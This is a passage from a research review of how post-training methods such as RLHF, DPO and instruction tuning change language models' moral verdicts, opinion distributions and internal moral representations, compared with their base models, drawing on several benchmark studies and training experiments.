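| Always an even split | 0.46 | 0 | 0.23 | |
| Always certain, and right on clear cases | 0 | 0.46 | 0.23 | |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B, post-trained | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

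Post-trained Llama 3 and Gemma are almost perfect on the clear cases and almost as certain on the ambiguous ones. Gemma's score of 0.46 is close to the worst possible against a 50/50 target. This pattern matches what the theory of preference training predicts, on moral questions and with the same method for both models. Because the models went through several training stages, the results don't show which stage caused it.

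All three base models do better than an even split on the clear cases. Gemma's distance is roughly what a model would get by always giving the better action a probability of 91%. The equivalent figure is 87% for Llama 3 and only 67% for Llama 2. The base models can therefore tell clear moral cases from ambiguous ones, since their probabilities move toward certainty in the clear cases and toward an even split in the ambiguous ones.

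The ambiguous cases on their own are much weaker evidence. Nobody measured what people think of them, and a model that guessed at random would match the 50/50 target perfectly. The target may also be wrong, because *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes one of the two actions in these scenarios as closer to common sense, even though both are unfavorable. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer and can either leave the badly injured animal on the road or kill it to end its pain. If 80% of people would kill the deer, a model that gives that choice a 90% probability is closer to them than one that gives it 50%.

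The post-trained Llama 2 model scored 0.59 on clear cases, which is worse than a coin toss. A model would get this score if it preferred the worse action about 70% of the time. It seems unlikely that a chat model would favor drivers hitting pedestrians. The more likely explanation is that its first-token probabilities were a poor guide to its verdicts, as in Wang and colleagues' test.

### A panel of community models

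*Modular Pluralism* mainly presents a method for restoring the spread of answers without retraining the main model. The team fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, called community models. Three were trained on news and three on social media, with one of each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text.

To match a population, each of six community models writes a comment on the question. The main model answers the question six times, each time with a different comment in its prompt, which gives six sets of probabilities. The method averages these and can weight them by the size of each community, such as the share of registered Democrats. The main model can also give a single balanced reply by summarizing all six comments, or a reply from one perspective by picking the comment that fits best.

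On MoralChoice, the panel halved the overall distance of post-trained Llama 2 and reduced that of the other two post-trained models by 16% and 26%. It helped the base models less, and it increased base Gemma's distance. Post-trained Gemma remained very certain on the ambiguous cases, at 0.35 instead of 0.46, so six differently slanted comments often failed to change its answer.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the panel reduced the average distance from 0.36 to 0.27 for davinci-002 and from 0.44 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Averaging six answers would increase a confident model's spread even if the comments were useless, which could explain part of GPT-3.5-turbo's improvement. This explanation is less convincing for davinci-002, because the panel barely changed that model's entropy on OpinionQA, the other survey dataset (1.07 without the panel and 1.06 with it). Its better match with people probably came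 from moving probability to the right options.

The improvement was largest for the United States, at 26%, and smallest for Nigeria, at 9%, presumably because the community models were trained on American news and mostly Western forums. When the team added a model trained on text about African culture, the match with Nigeria and Kenya improved.

Without the panel, the two Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters were almost equally far from people, at 0.33 for the base model and 0.32 for the post-trained one. Sorensen and colleagues had found a large gap between the same two models on questions from the same dataset. The two teams used different prompts and samples of questions, and those choices can apparently create or remove the whole effect of post-training for this pair.

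### Predicting people's moves in games

The largest study of matched pairs has no moral verdicts in it. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs from 23 model families predict people's choices in games. They gave each model the rules and the history of a game, then read the probability it assigned to the player's next move. The data contain 10,050 decisions from four kinds of multi-round game:

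- *Bargaining*: two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round.
- *Persuasion*: a seller who profits from every sale describes a product of good or bad quality, and the buyer decides whether to trust the description, over 20 rounds.
- *Negotiation*: a buyer and a seller exchange prices, and either can leave for another partner.
- *Repeated matrix games*: players choose between two moves for ten rounds, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

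The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22. The base models led in all four kinds of game, with scores ranging from 81–13 in the matrix games to 25–1 in negotiation.

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game could have given 480 comparisons, but about half are missing. The team excluded a pair from a game if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted moves, or if both models' predictions had a correlation below 0.3 with people's choices. The base models still led under every other threshold the team tried.

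The chat format accounts for little of the difference between base and post-trained models. The main comparison gave base models plain text and post-trained models their usual chat format, which might have put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. But base models won five times as often as post-trained models when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat format, which base models had never seen in training. Other tests varied the instructions, for instance by asking the model to predict what a human would do or to play a selfish character. Over the ten wordings that produced enough usable answers, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

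Noise can't explain it either. A model that always answered 50% would have no correlation with people's choices, and one that answered at random would have a correlation near zero. The base models must have learned something about when people accept an offer or retaliate. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the overall spread of answers is right, so this isn't evidence of distributional agreement.

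The result reverses when there is no history. On one-shot matrix games, post-trained models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. On choices between two lotteries, post-trained models won 62 to 28. Even in the multi-round games, they were ahead in the first round (61 to 32 in bargaining) and fell behind from the second round on (82 to 4).

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training makes models predict what people approve of, which is often a poor guide to how people behave after someone has cheated them. They point out that in the one-shot games, people's choices followed game theory fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62), and the post-trained models' predictions followed it more closely than the base models' did. Post-training can't simply have damaged the models' ability to predict people, or the models would have done worse everywhere. But the one-shot games are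 textbook examples, so post-trained models may just be better at recalling the textbook answers.

It is unclear which half of this result applies to moral judgment. Most moral dilemmas in these studies are one-shot questions about what is right rather than what someone did, and both features favor the post-trained models. Asking what people would actually do in the same dilemma might favor the base models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) hints that post-training affects the difference between "should" and "would" answers, but it compares only post-trained versions of OLMo, without a base model.

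### Varied wording without human answers

Other before-and-after studies measure only how varied a model's text is. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had models answer each question in TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, ten times and grouped answers that shared much of their wording. All ten answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions with the post-trained Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.0% with its base model.

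In a chain of models built on Mistral-7B, the figure rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The average entropy of each next word fell from 1.18 to 1.06 and then to 0.78. Liu therefore attributes the increase to DPO, which had a larger effect than instruction tuning in this chain. But Tulu 3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, reached only 0.5%, so the method alone doesn't determine the result.

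These numbers are not compared with a distribution of human answers. Ten different answers to a factual question may include more wrong ones. Variety in wording is also weak evidence of variety in moral judgment, since a base model could excuse the sister who skipped the wedding in ten different ways without ever calling her wrong.

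## Experiments that control the post-training data and method

Comparing a company's model before and after post-training can't separate the effects of the data, the method and the amount of training. Researchers who do the training themselves can vary one of these at a time, so their experiments are the best evidence on causes. However, their models are mostly small, and their questions are more often about political and cultural values than about whether an act was wrong.

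### One base model, two instruction datasets

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They instruction-tuned copies of each model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca has about 47,000 examples, which are mostly practical tasks, and text-davinci-003 generated the responses.

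The researchers asked each model 550 questions at regular checkpoints, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified the replies as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Training an identical copy on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but raised the share in favor of immigration by 15 points. The choice of dataset must have caused the difference, though the datasets differ in size as well as content, with WildChat about five times as large.

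The models' new stances resembled those in their training data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach values, so a developer who only wants a model to follow instructions can accidentally change its stance on immigration.

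These results don't completely separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of RLHF, because both datasets contain responses from models that had already been trained with RLHF. A model tuned on GPT-3.5's responses can learn to refuse through instruction tuning alone, but GPT-3.5 may have learned to refuse from OpenAI's preference training.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the tuned models on about 61,000 preference comparisons from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, two widely used datasets. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization). SimPO works like DPO but doesn't measure responses against a starting model, and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred response and the rejected one.

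They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to the preferred and rejected responses, which usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both responses to a question about abortion are neutral, training the model to prefer the clearer one doesn't teach it a stance on abortion. The theory of preference training also predicts little change when two stances earn similar rewards.

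Their own figures for UltraFeedback show larger changes than "minimal" suggests. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

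SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, while Alpaca raised support for immigration by 15. The neutral share also fell in all nine comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. Ordinary preference data apparently carry a weak signal about stance. Annotators might simply have preferred replies that answered the question to replies that avoided it.

### Preference data with a clear contrast

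To find out whether the data or the methods had limited the changes, Bhatia and colleagues collected 9,453 prompts and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two responses to each, one strongly supporting a value and one strongly opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset. The supportive response was always preferred in one version and always rejected in the other.

The next table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained in the smaller Llama model that had been tuned on WildChat.

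| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| | Opposition | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| | Opposition | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| | Opposition | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| | Opposition | +14 | +81 | −1 |

With DPO, the same mostly neutral model came to strongly favor or strongly oppose abortion, depending only on which responses were labeled as preferred. Preference training can therefore overturn what instruction tuning taught if the responses being compared differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO moves a model only partway toward a stance it seldom took before. This fits the immigration result but not the abortion result, where a gain of 90 points left almost no room for any other view.

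The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they did find that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. These settings follow common practice, so the table is a fair guide to what each method does as people usually run it, but it can't show how the methods would compare under equally strong training.

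PPO also had large effects in the models that started from Alpaca. When the preferred responses expressed opposition, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points and to progressive economic policies by 54. However, the paper reports exactly the same changes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set must be a mistake. If either is right, PPO doesn't always preserve the stances that a model learned in instruction tuning.

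### Trolley problems before and after DPO

Those questions don't cover verdicts on specific acts. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with 640 self-driving-car dilemmas modeled on the Moral Machine. It compares four open models after instruction tuning with the same models after DPO. It doesn't control the data, which each developer chose, but comparing consecutive checkpoints isolates the DPO stage.

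The models explained their reasoning and then chose whom to save. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, such as the number of lives saved, and deontological ones, which concern duties and rights such as equal treatment. The reason score below is the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones. The second score is 1 for a model that always saves the larger group, 0 for one that always saves the smaller, and 0.5 for one that chooses at random.

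| Model | Reason score | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.07 → −0.12 | 0.80 → 0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 → 0.15 | rose from 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 → −0.10 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.62 |

After DPO, the three larger models gave more deontological reasons, while Instella, the smallest, gave more consequentialist ones. With only one model that small, the exception could be due to its size, its data or chance.

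All four models saved the larger group more often after DPO. Since most people in the Moral Machine also preferred to save more lives, this probably increased the models' majority agreement. Three of the models gave fewer consequentialist reasons after DPO, but the deontological category includes egalitarianism, and counting every life equally can also favor saving the larger group. Samway and colleagues found that models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

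Samway and colleagues suggest that the preference for larger groups may be present in the preference data. Some of the change could also come from models understanding the question better, at least for Instella, which did no better than chance before DPO. DPO's effect is also modest compared with the prompt's. Averaged over all the models in the study, the score for saving the larger group was 0.79 when the prompt asked for the reasoning before the decision and 0.64 when it asked for the decision first. That difference of 0.15 is bigger than any of the three increases from DPO that the table gives in full.

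### Training toward one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues kept the goal of training fixed and varied the training method and how strongly it pushed the model toward that goal. Their main test questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday choices between two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question belongs to one of six cultural dimensions proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism versus collectivism, or deference to authority versus equal standing.

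The team trained a separate copy of a model toward each end of each dimension, for 12 runs in all, and tested it on questions it hadn't seen. They measured three things:

- *Default*: how often the model favors the trained side when the prompt mentions neither.
- *Steerability*: how often it chooses the right answer for both sides when told which one to follow.
- *Recognition*: how often it can say which answer fits each side, whatever it would choose itself.

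The table gives the results of instruction tuning on Llama 3.1. The last column is for a further round of training described below.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of roughly 1,400 updates. The final models also chose the trained side on 99% of questions about work and family, although the team had left all of those questions out of the training.

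Preference training had similar effects, though they depended on the strength of the training. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. Steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5, where the KL penalty was strongest, and fell below 25% at β = 20. A model with a narrow default therefore hasn't necessarily lost the other views.

After RLHF, Llama 3.1 models defaulted to the side they were trained toward on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. At low values of β, the models mostly kept their initial lean, as the formula for RLHF's optimum predicts when the reward gap times β is small.

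These RLHF runs were unusual because the model wrote no responses during training. Training only compared the probabilities of the two listed answers, so both could become improbable. At β = 10, the final models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, which makes the multiple-choice results unreliable. The written answers support the shift in the default, with scores rising from 4.4 at β = 5 to 6.2 at β = 1,000 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side.

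In the written answers, by contrast, steerability fell as RLHF went on but was no worse at high β. By the end of training, it was lowest at β = 10 and among the highest at β = 1,000. More training and a weaker penalty are both forms of stronger optimization, but they apparently affect steerability differently.

### When a quarter of the labels disagree

Real annotators rarely agree completely, so Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. Each reward gap in the table is the typical difference in reward between the two answers, averaged over the 12 reward models of that kind.

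| Labels for the trained side | Reward gap | Default at β = 5 | Default at β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.34 | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 0.13 | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | about 0.01 or less | 47% | 70% |

At β = 1,000, labels that agreed 75% of the time produced the same default as unanimous labels. This fits the theory that strong optimization turns a majority into near-unanimity. The dissenting labels shrank the reward gap by more than half, but even the smaller gap has a very large effect when multiplied by 1,000.

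The gaps are much smaller than the theory suggests. A reward model that fit a 75/25 vote exactly would produce a gap of 1.1, but the observed gap was 0.13. This is probably because Dierking and colleagues trained each reward model for only six or seven steps. A β of 5 therefore had a much weaker effect here than in the earlier calculations.

The nearly even labels gave a default of 70%, meaning that the model favored the trained side on 70% of the questions. This figure would be the same whether the model favored its answer by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1, so it doesn't show that any disagreement remained in the model's answers. The reward models fitted to these labels scored the majority's side higher on about two thirds of the unseen questions, so a language model that always chose the higher-scoring answer would have a default close to 70% without showing doubt about any question.

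The reversed labels also differ from real disagreement because they are spread across questions at random, whereas people tend to agree on some cases and split on others. A reward model trained on many votes per question could learn which cases are contested, but it couldn't learn this from random reversals.

### Losing sight of the other side

Dierking and colleagues ask whether the trained models couldn't identify the answer that fits the opposing view, or could identify it but didn't give it. When steering failed, the models had usually failed to recognize that answer too, so the researchers lean toward the first explanation.

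A third possibility is that the models learned a habit of picking one kind of option and carried it over to a question about something else. The 11% score suggests this. A model passes a question only if it is right about both sides, so guessing would give a score of 25%. A score well below that means the models tended to name the trained side's answer whichever side the question described.

The models' written answers support this. Late in training, the models chose the trained side's option on almost every question, even when told to follow the other side. When they had to answer in their own words, without options, the same models still argued for the side they had been told to take, though less firmly than before. Their score on the seven-point scale, where 7 now means fully following the instruction, fell from 6.3 to 4.9.

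Steerability also recovered quickly. Dierking and colleagues trained the one-sided Llama models only to identify which answer fits which view. Steerability returned to 95%, even though this training never asked the models to adopt a view. The default stayed on the trained side for an average of 90% of questions, but in one run it fell to 35%. The team points out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the models may have learned how to handle such prompts more than anything about the views themselves.

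A second experiment weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steerability. The team repeated the instruction tuning with Pew survey questions on which two groups have opposite majorities. On politics, where the groups were very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans, steerability fell from 46% to 31% but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. On religion, where the groups were atheists and Protestants, steerability fell from 42% to 32% while recognition rose from 14% to 19%. If the two can move in opposite directions, failing to recognize the other side's answer can't be the whole reason steerability fell. Recognition training still raised both measures well above their starting levels.

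### Whether RLHF is to blame

What the post-training data favor seems to matter more than which training method is used, so RLHF alone is too simple an explanation for one-sided models. When the data favored one side, instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF all moved the model's default toward it. Instruction tuning alone gave Bhatia and colleagues' models new stances and made Dierking and colleagues' models almost impossible to steer in multiple-choice tests.

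RLHF can also suppress minority views. When labelers disagree, a reward model can learn to favor the majority's answer, and optimizing strongly for reward then removes most of the minority's influence. Instruction tuning on the same labels should in theory preserve more of the disagreement, though Dierking and colleagues didn't test this. Text-davinci-003's near-certainty on opinion polls could come from this amplification of the majority view or from OpenAI's undisclosed preference data.

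Reinforcement learning can make a model more decisive even when the reward favors no particular verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma model argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, compared them with each other without human input, and received a reward for the better ones.

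After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, down from 14.3%. On everyday advice posts, the share of hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%, so its judgment didn't improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the reward favored words such as "must" and "should", so the model was partly learning to sound firm. Annotators who like confident writing could also make a chatbot sound firmer, even if they don't agree on any moral question.

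It is uncertain how much of this applies to commercial models. Dierking and colleagues trained on 219 to 254 questions that all pointed the same way, whereas a company mixes many kinds of data, most of which have nothing to do with values. They ran each configuration once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The experiment on GPT-4.1 mini used a commercial model, but OpenAI had already post-trained it, so the experiment shows only the effect of further training.

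Bhatia and colleagues' finding that ordinary preference data change little may not apply to companies that write detailed rules for contested topics. Such rules would tend to produce the clear contrasts that made DPO powerful in their experiment. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini. The general lessons about data and strength are likely to carry over, but the percentages probably won't.

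### Choosing how often each view appears

If the data and the objective cause the narrowing, changing either one should reduce it. Dierking and colleagues' stance-distribution matching changes the objective. A developer sets the share of answers that should express each view, and training maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − (1/η) × KL(model's mix of views ‖ target mix).

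A smaller η enforces the target more strictly. Dierking and colleagues prove that the new term changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, relative probabilities stay the same as under ordinary RLHF, so better-written answers are still more likely.

In the earlier example, a model that starts evenly split and learns from a 60/40 vote gives the majority verdict 98% of the time at β = 10, and closer to 100% as β grows. With a 60/40 target and η = 1, the figure is 68% at β = 10 and never exceeds 69% at any β. It stays above 60% because the reward is still higher for the majority verdict.

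The practical version uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and another to place each answer on a seven-point scale between the two views. Answers that express an underrepresented view earn a bonus. Dierking and colleagues tried it in two runs, each of which rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix of views for a second value.

In the first run, the reward favored competition and status, and the probability that the model took that side rose from 43% to 97%. The KL divergence between the model's stances on authority and the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the KL divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. This improvement was proportionally smaller, partly because many of the questions involved both values, so the reward and the target conflicted.

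This version matches the target mix across all relevant questions combined, rather than on each one. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always siding with authority on half the questions and always against it on the other half. Its answers would look balanced overall but show no disagreement about any single case. The method also leaves the developer to choose the target, which is a moral and political decision.

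### Training on the human split

The other remedy is to include people's disagreement in the training data. The model is trained to match the share of people who chose each option, rather than to give one target answer per question. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the OpinionQA polls, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining.

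After fine-tuning, the model's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Some of that gain may come from making an overconfident model less certain. Jo tested this by applying one temperature setting to the original model's answers, which leaves the top-ranked option unchanged. That alone reduced the distance to 0.17. The fine-tuned model's further improvement suggests it also learned something about which answers people prefer.

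The gains transferred between topics. Jo trained separate models on eight topics, including religion, politics and gender, and nearly every model also agreed more with people on the other topics. The improvements were largest between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions. If the same is true of moral questions, a developer might not need human verdicts on every kind of dilemma, though none of these studies tested this.

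The fine-tuned model also did worse on almost all of the general-knowledge subjects that Jo shows, perhaps because it had learned to spread its probability over the answer letters and did so even when only one was correct. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on general knowledge but often told jokes without a punchline.

The change may also be limited to multiple-choice answers. Jo generated 100 written replies to each of eight open questions, including one about the death penalty, and saw no clear difference between the original model and the one trained on opinion polls. A model can therefore learn to divide its probability among lettered options much as people divide their answers, and still write the same kind of reply to open questions.

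## Whether post-training changes moral knowledge or only its expression

As with Jo's model, a model's answers in one format may reveal only part of what it has learned. "Knowledge" here means only that the model's internal state, or its answers to some prompt, differ between one kind of case and another.

According to the teaching hypothesis, post-training gives a model moral distinctions that the base model lacked. According to the selection hypothesis, the base model has already learned these distinctions from text, and post-training determines which ones shape the assistant's replies. The Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues is a recent version of the selection hypothesis. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes it as the view that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them,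 the Assistant.

If post-training teaches a model new moral knowledge, the base model's internal state should separate moral categories poorly, and no prompt should make it give the post-trained model's verdicts. If post-training only selects which existing knowledge the model expresses, the base model should already separate those categories, and a suitable prompt should produce replies similar to the post-trained model's. Views that post-training removed from the default replies should also return on request or after a little retraining.

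### Directions for the moral foundations

At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for the moral foundations in these numbers, using seven matched pairs with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It covers every foundation except liberty. The method has four steps:

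1. Collect about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and another 200 in which somebody merely breaks a social norm.
2. Give each scenario to the model and record the hidden state at the last token, in every layer.
3. For care, average the hidden states of the care scenarios and subtract the average for a contrasting set, such as the broken norms. The result, scaled to a length of one, is the care direction.
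4. Score new text by how far its hidden state points in that direction.

The team then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the labeled posts' scores differed significantly from those of the comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

This supports the selection hypothesis, though less strongly than a reader might infer from 35 out of 35. If the scores are bell-shaped, a gap of 0.71 means that a labeled post outscores a comparison post about 69% of the time, and a gap of 0.16 means about 55%, where chance is 50%. The team also used the best layer for each combination, which makes all the gaps look larger.

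Loyalty had the smallest median gap (0.24) and authority the largest (0.39). Kirgis found that models differed most from Americans on loyalty, so that difference may begin in pretraining, although detecting that a post is about loyalty is a different task from deciding how much weight to give loyalty.

Post-training changed the directions differently in each model family. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but narrowed all five gaps in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by 0.09 to 0.34. The largest Llama barely changed. The team compared each base model with its post-trained version at the layer where the base model did best, so a small decline would be likely even if post-training had no effect.

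The team also tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to the hidden state while the model filled in a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Post-training increased the average effect from 0.41 to 1.42 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral, but reduced it to between a quarter and a half of its original size in the Qwen models. In Llama and Mistral, post-training seems to have strengthened the link between a distinction the base model already made and the answers it gives. Getting better at answering questionnaires can't fully explain the increase, because that should have increased the effect in Qwen too.

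### Why a readable direction may go unused

A direction in the hidden state shows that the state contains some information, but the model may not use it to reach its verdicts. For example, posts about loyalty often mention families, teams and armies, so a direction could separate them from other posts by vocabulary alone.

The same problem affects linear probes, which learn from labeled examples how much weight to give each number in the hidden state. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of the six foundations at each of 16 layers. Each probe has 2,048 adjustable weights, so it could succeed by relying on cues that the model itself doesn't use.

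Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how easily this can mislead. In a small Llama model, they found 91 "features" (directions that a separate network learns from the model's hidden states) that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones in phrases such as "is typically". They then swapped the last words and measured the features' average activation again.

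| Prompt | Original ending | Swapped ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The features mostly responded to the word "morally" and had little to do with what the prompt was about.

Liga and colleagues tested which parts of a model affect its verdicts, using pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They copied the output of one attention head, a component that carries information between tokens, from one phrase to the other and measured how far the verdict moved. They repeated this in seven matched pairs of models and identified the ten most important heads in each model. On a separate moral benchmark, removing these heads reduced the models' separation between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

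The same heads mattered just as much for judgments about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. The models could still tell these standards apart, favoring the human annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time when asked what a phrase was "a matter of". But in seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carried this information weakened the moral preference by only 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all. So a model can distinguish morality from etiquette without making much use of the distinction in its verdicts.

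Post-training changed little about which attention heads contributed most. The heads' shares of the total effect in each base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with their shares in its post-trained version. This favors the view that post-training selects from what the base model already learned, but Liga and colleagues gave the post-trained models plain text instead of their usual chat format, which may have made them behave more like base models.

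### A new mechanism for refusal

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 at 25 points in its training. Three directions separated moral from neutral text. After 1,000 steps, they were already close to their positions at the end of pretraining (a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical). Instruction tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning left them there.

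A probe that distinguishes moral from neutral text scored 100% at every checkpoint. That fits the selection hypothesis, but perfect scores throughout mean the test is too easy to show whether moral knowledge was gained or lost. The task is also much easier than judging a hard dilemma.

Refusal, by contrast, was mostly new after post-training. The direction that controlled it had a similarity of only 0.155 to the nearest equivalent in the base model, and about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the three moral directions. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's score on moral judgment (0.73 against 0.75). Post-training had therefore built a behavior that used little of the moral information available. Llama's refusals, however, drew on much broader moral content.

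Studies of character traits also suggest that post-training builds on earlier learning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions taken from base checkpoints could steer the post-trained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about desired values from the start of pretraining. On a test of those values, the base model scored 52.1%, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training designed to bring the values out. The base model may have learned values that its answers didn't reveal, or the added material may have made the values easier to teach in post-training.

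### Several views in one reply

Prompting can test this without reading hidden states. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) asked whether the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral could produce a chat model's replies without further training. They gave the base models example questions and answers, along with hints about the content of the chat model's reply. With this help, the base models' replies resembled the chat models' about as closely as the chat models' replies to the same question resembled each other.

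The base model must therefore be able to produce these replies. But the hints gave away part of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model would have found or preferred the content on its own. Post-training could add the tendency to choose such replies without a hint.

Lake and colleagues also re-examined the claim that post-training destroys diversity. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, asking each question five times. GPT-4 classified each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, but its answer often changed between samples. The chat model presented both sides more often and was much more consistent. Its replies were also about 11 times as long.

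Lake and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the information in the base and chat models' replies to a smaller set of open-ended questions. When a base model's reply contained something the chat model left out, the reply was usually unhelpful. They conclude that post-training mostly removes poor content and gathers useful information into a single reply, which increases Overton pluralism even as distributional pluralism falls. This is probably an improvement for someone who reads only one reply.

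This only partly answers the charge. A reply that gives both sides reads much the same whether people split 95/5 or 55/45, so it can hide how contested a question is. GPT-4 also judged what counted as useful, and it may favor replies like its own. Many of the questions were about facts, where a missing "no" may not matter.

The reply helps even less with one-word verdicts, because a verdict like "acceptable" can't include the case against. A chat model that would present both views in a paragraph can give only one, and if it gives the same one every time, the data won't include the other.

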